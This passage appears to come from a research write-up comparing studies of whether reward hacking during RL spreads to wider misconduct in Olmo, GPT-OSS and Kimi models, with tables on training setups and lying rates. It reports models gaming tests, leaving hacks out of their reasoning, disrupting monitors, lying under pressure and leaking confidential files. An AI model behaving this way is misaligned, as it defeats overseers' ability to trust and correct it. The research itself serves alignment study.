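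Hacking may not have caused all of the misconduct. The documents alone raised the misconduct scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any RL. Olmo 7B's average also rose slightly in a control run where the hacks didn't work, so its increase is harder to attribute to hacking. However, the rise on the colleague test was clear for both Olmo models.

### The effect of the KL penalty

A KL penalty lowers the reward as the model's token probabilities move away from those of its starting checkpoint. Olmo 7B hacked at similar rates in runs with a penalty of 0 and 0.02, but with the higher penalty its written reasoning more often left out the hack. It would work through the problem normally and then submit a hack. This may be because the penalty applies to every token, so changing a long chain of reasoning incurs a larger penalty than changing a short answer.

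The researchers suspect that a model which hacks without reasoning about it has memorised a trick, and that memorising it leads to less misconduct elsewhere. A test of one released checkpoint supports the first claim. The model still hacked in all 20 samples after its written reasoning was deleted, although it could no longer solve the problems. The second claim has less support, because Olmo 7B's average misconduct score was 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with it. The researchers ran too few seeds to draw a firm conclusion from this comparison.

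### Why RL alone produced less misconduct

In the RL-only study, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B scored about zero on the same six tests after learning to hack, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before training. The researchers also tried to provoke misconduct by adding a prompt that called hacking evil and forbade it. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered, and scores on the misconduct tests barely changed.

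| | Open reproduction | RL-only study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Olmo 3 7B and 32B, GPT-OSS-20B and 120B | GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5 |
| How models learned of the hacks | prompt or synthetic documents | trial and error in RL |
| Hacks | three that work on almost any problem | many, some specific to a task |
| KL penalty | 0 to 0.02 | none |

Any of these differences might explain the results. Documents about hacking could lead a model to associate hacking with a malicious character, while a model that finds hacks by itself may treat them as just another technique. But the misbehaviour doesn't require documents, since Anthropic's models and some in the reproduction also misbehaved after learning the hacks from a prompt. A varied set of hacks might also teach a model separate tricks instead of a single habit of cheating.

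The results differ mainly between Olmo and the other models. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model in both studies, showed little wider misconduct in either. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt in the reproduction, it learned to hack and its misconduct score fell. Olmo had received much less post-training before the RL, whereas GPT-OSS and Kimi were finished releases. Earlier safety training might have limited the spread, but SFT on insecure code still produced misconduct in both GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5. Training Olmo on the RL-only study's tasks would help show whether the model or the method matters more.

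Khursheed and colleagues' protected tasks provide a useful check on milder effects. They measured lying with MASK, a test that pressures a model to state something it believes is false:

| Version of GPT-OSS-20B | Lying before RL | After protected tasks | After hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| Rules based on American interests | 18.2% | 22.7% | 20.0% |

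The first version's rate of dishonesty rose from 18.6% to 29.4% after training on hackable tasks, but more than half of that rise also occurred when the tests were protected, so hacking alone does not explain it. The second version lied less after training on hackable tasks than after training on protected ones. In simulated office work, harmful actions such as sending confidential files to outsiders became slightly more common after training on hackable tasks, but not after training on protected ones.

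After every kind of training, at most 0.5% of answers to eight general questions (one in 200) were seriously misaligned. Such questions can miss narrower misconduct, though. In the reproduction, GPT-OSS-20B gave misaligned answers to only 1.3% of general questions but disrupted a monitor in 18% of attempts.
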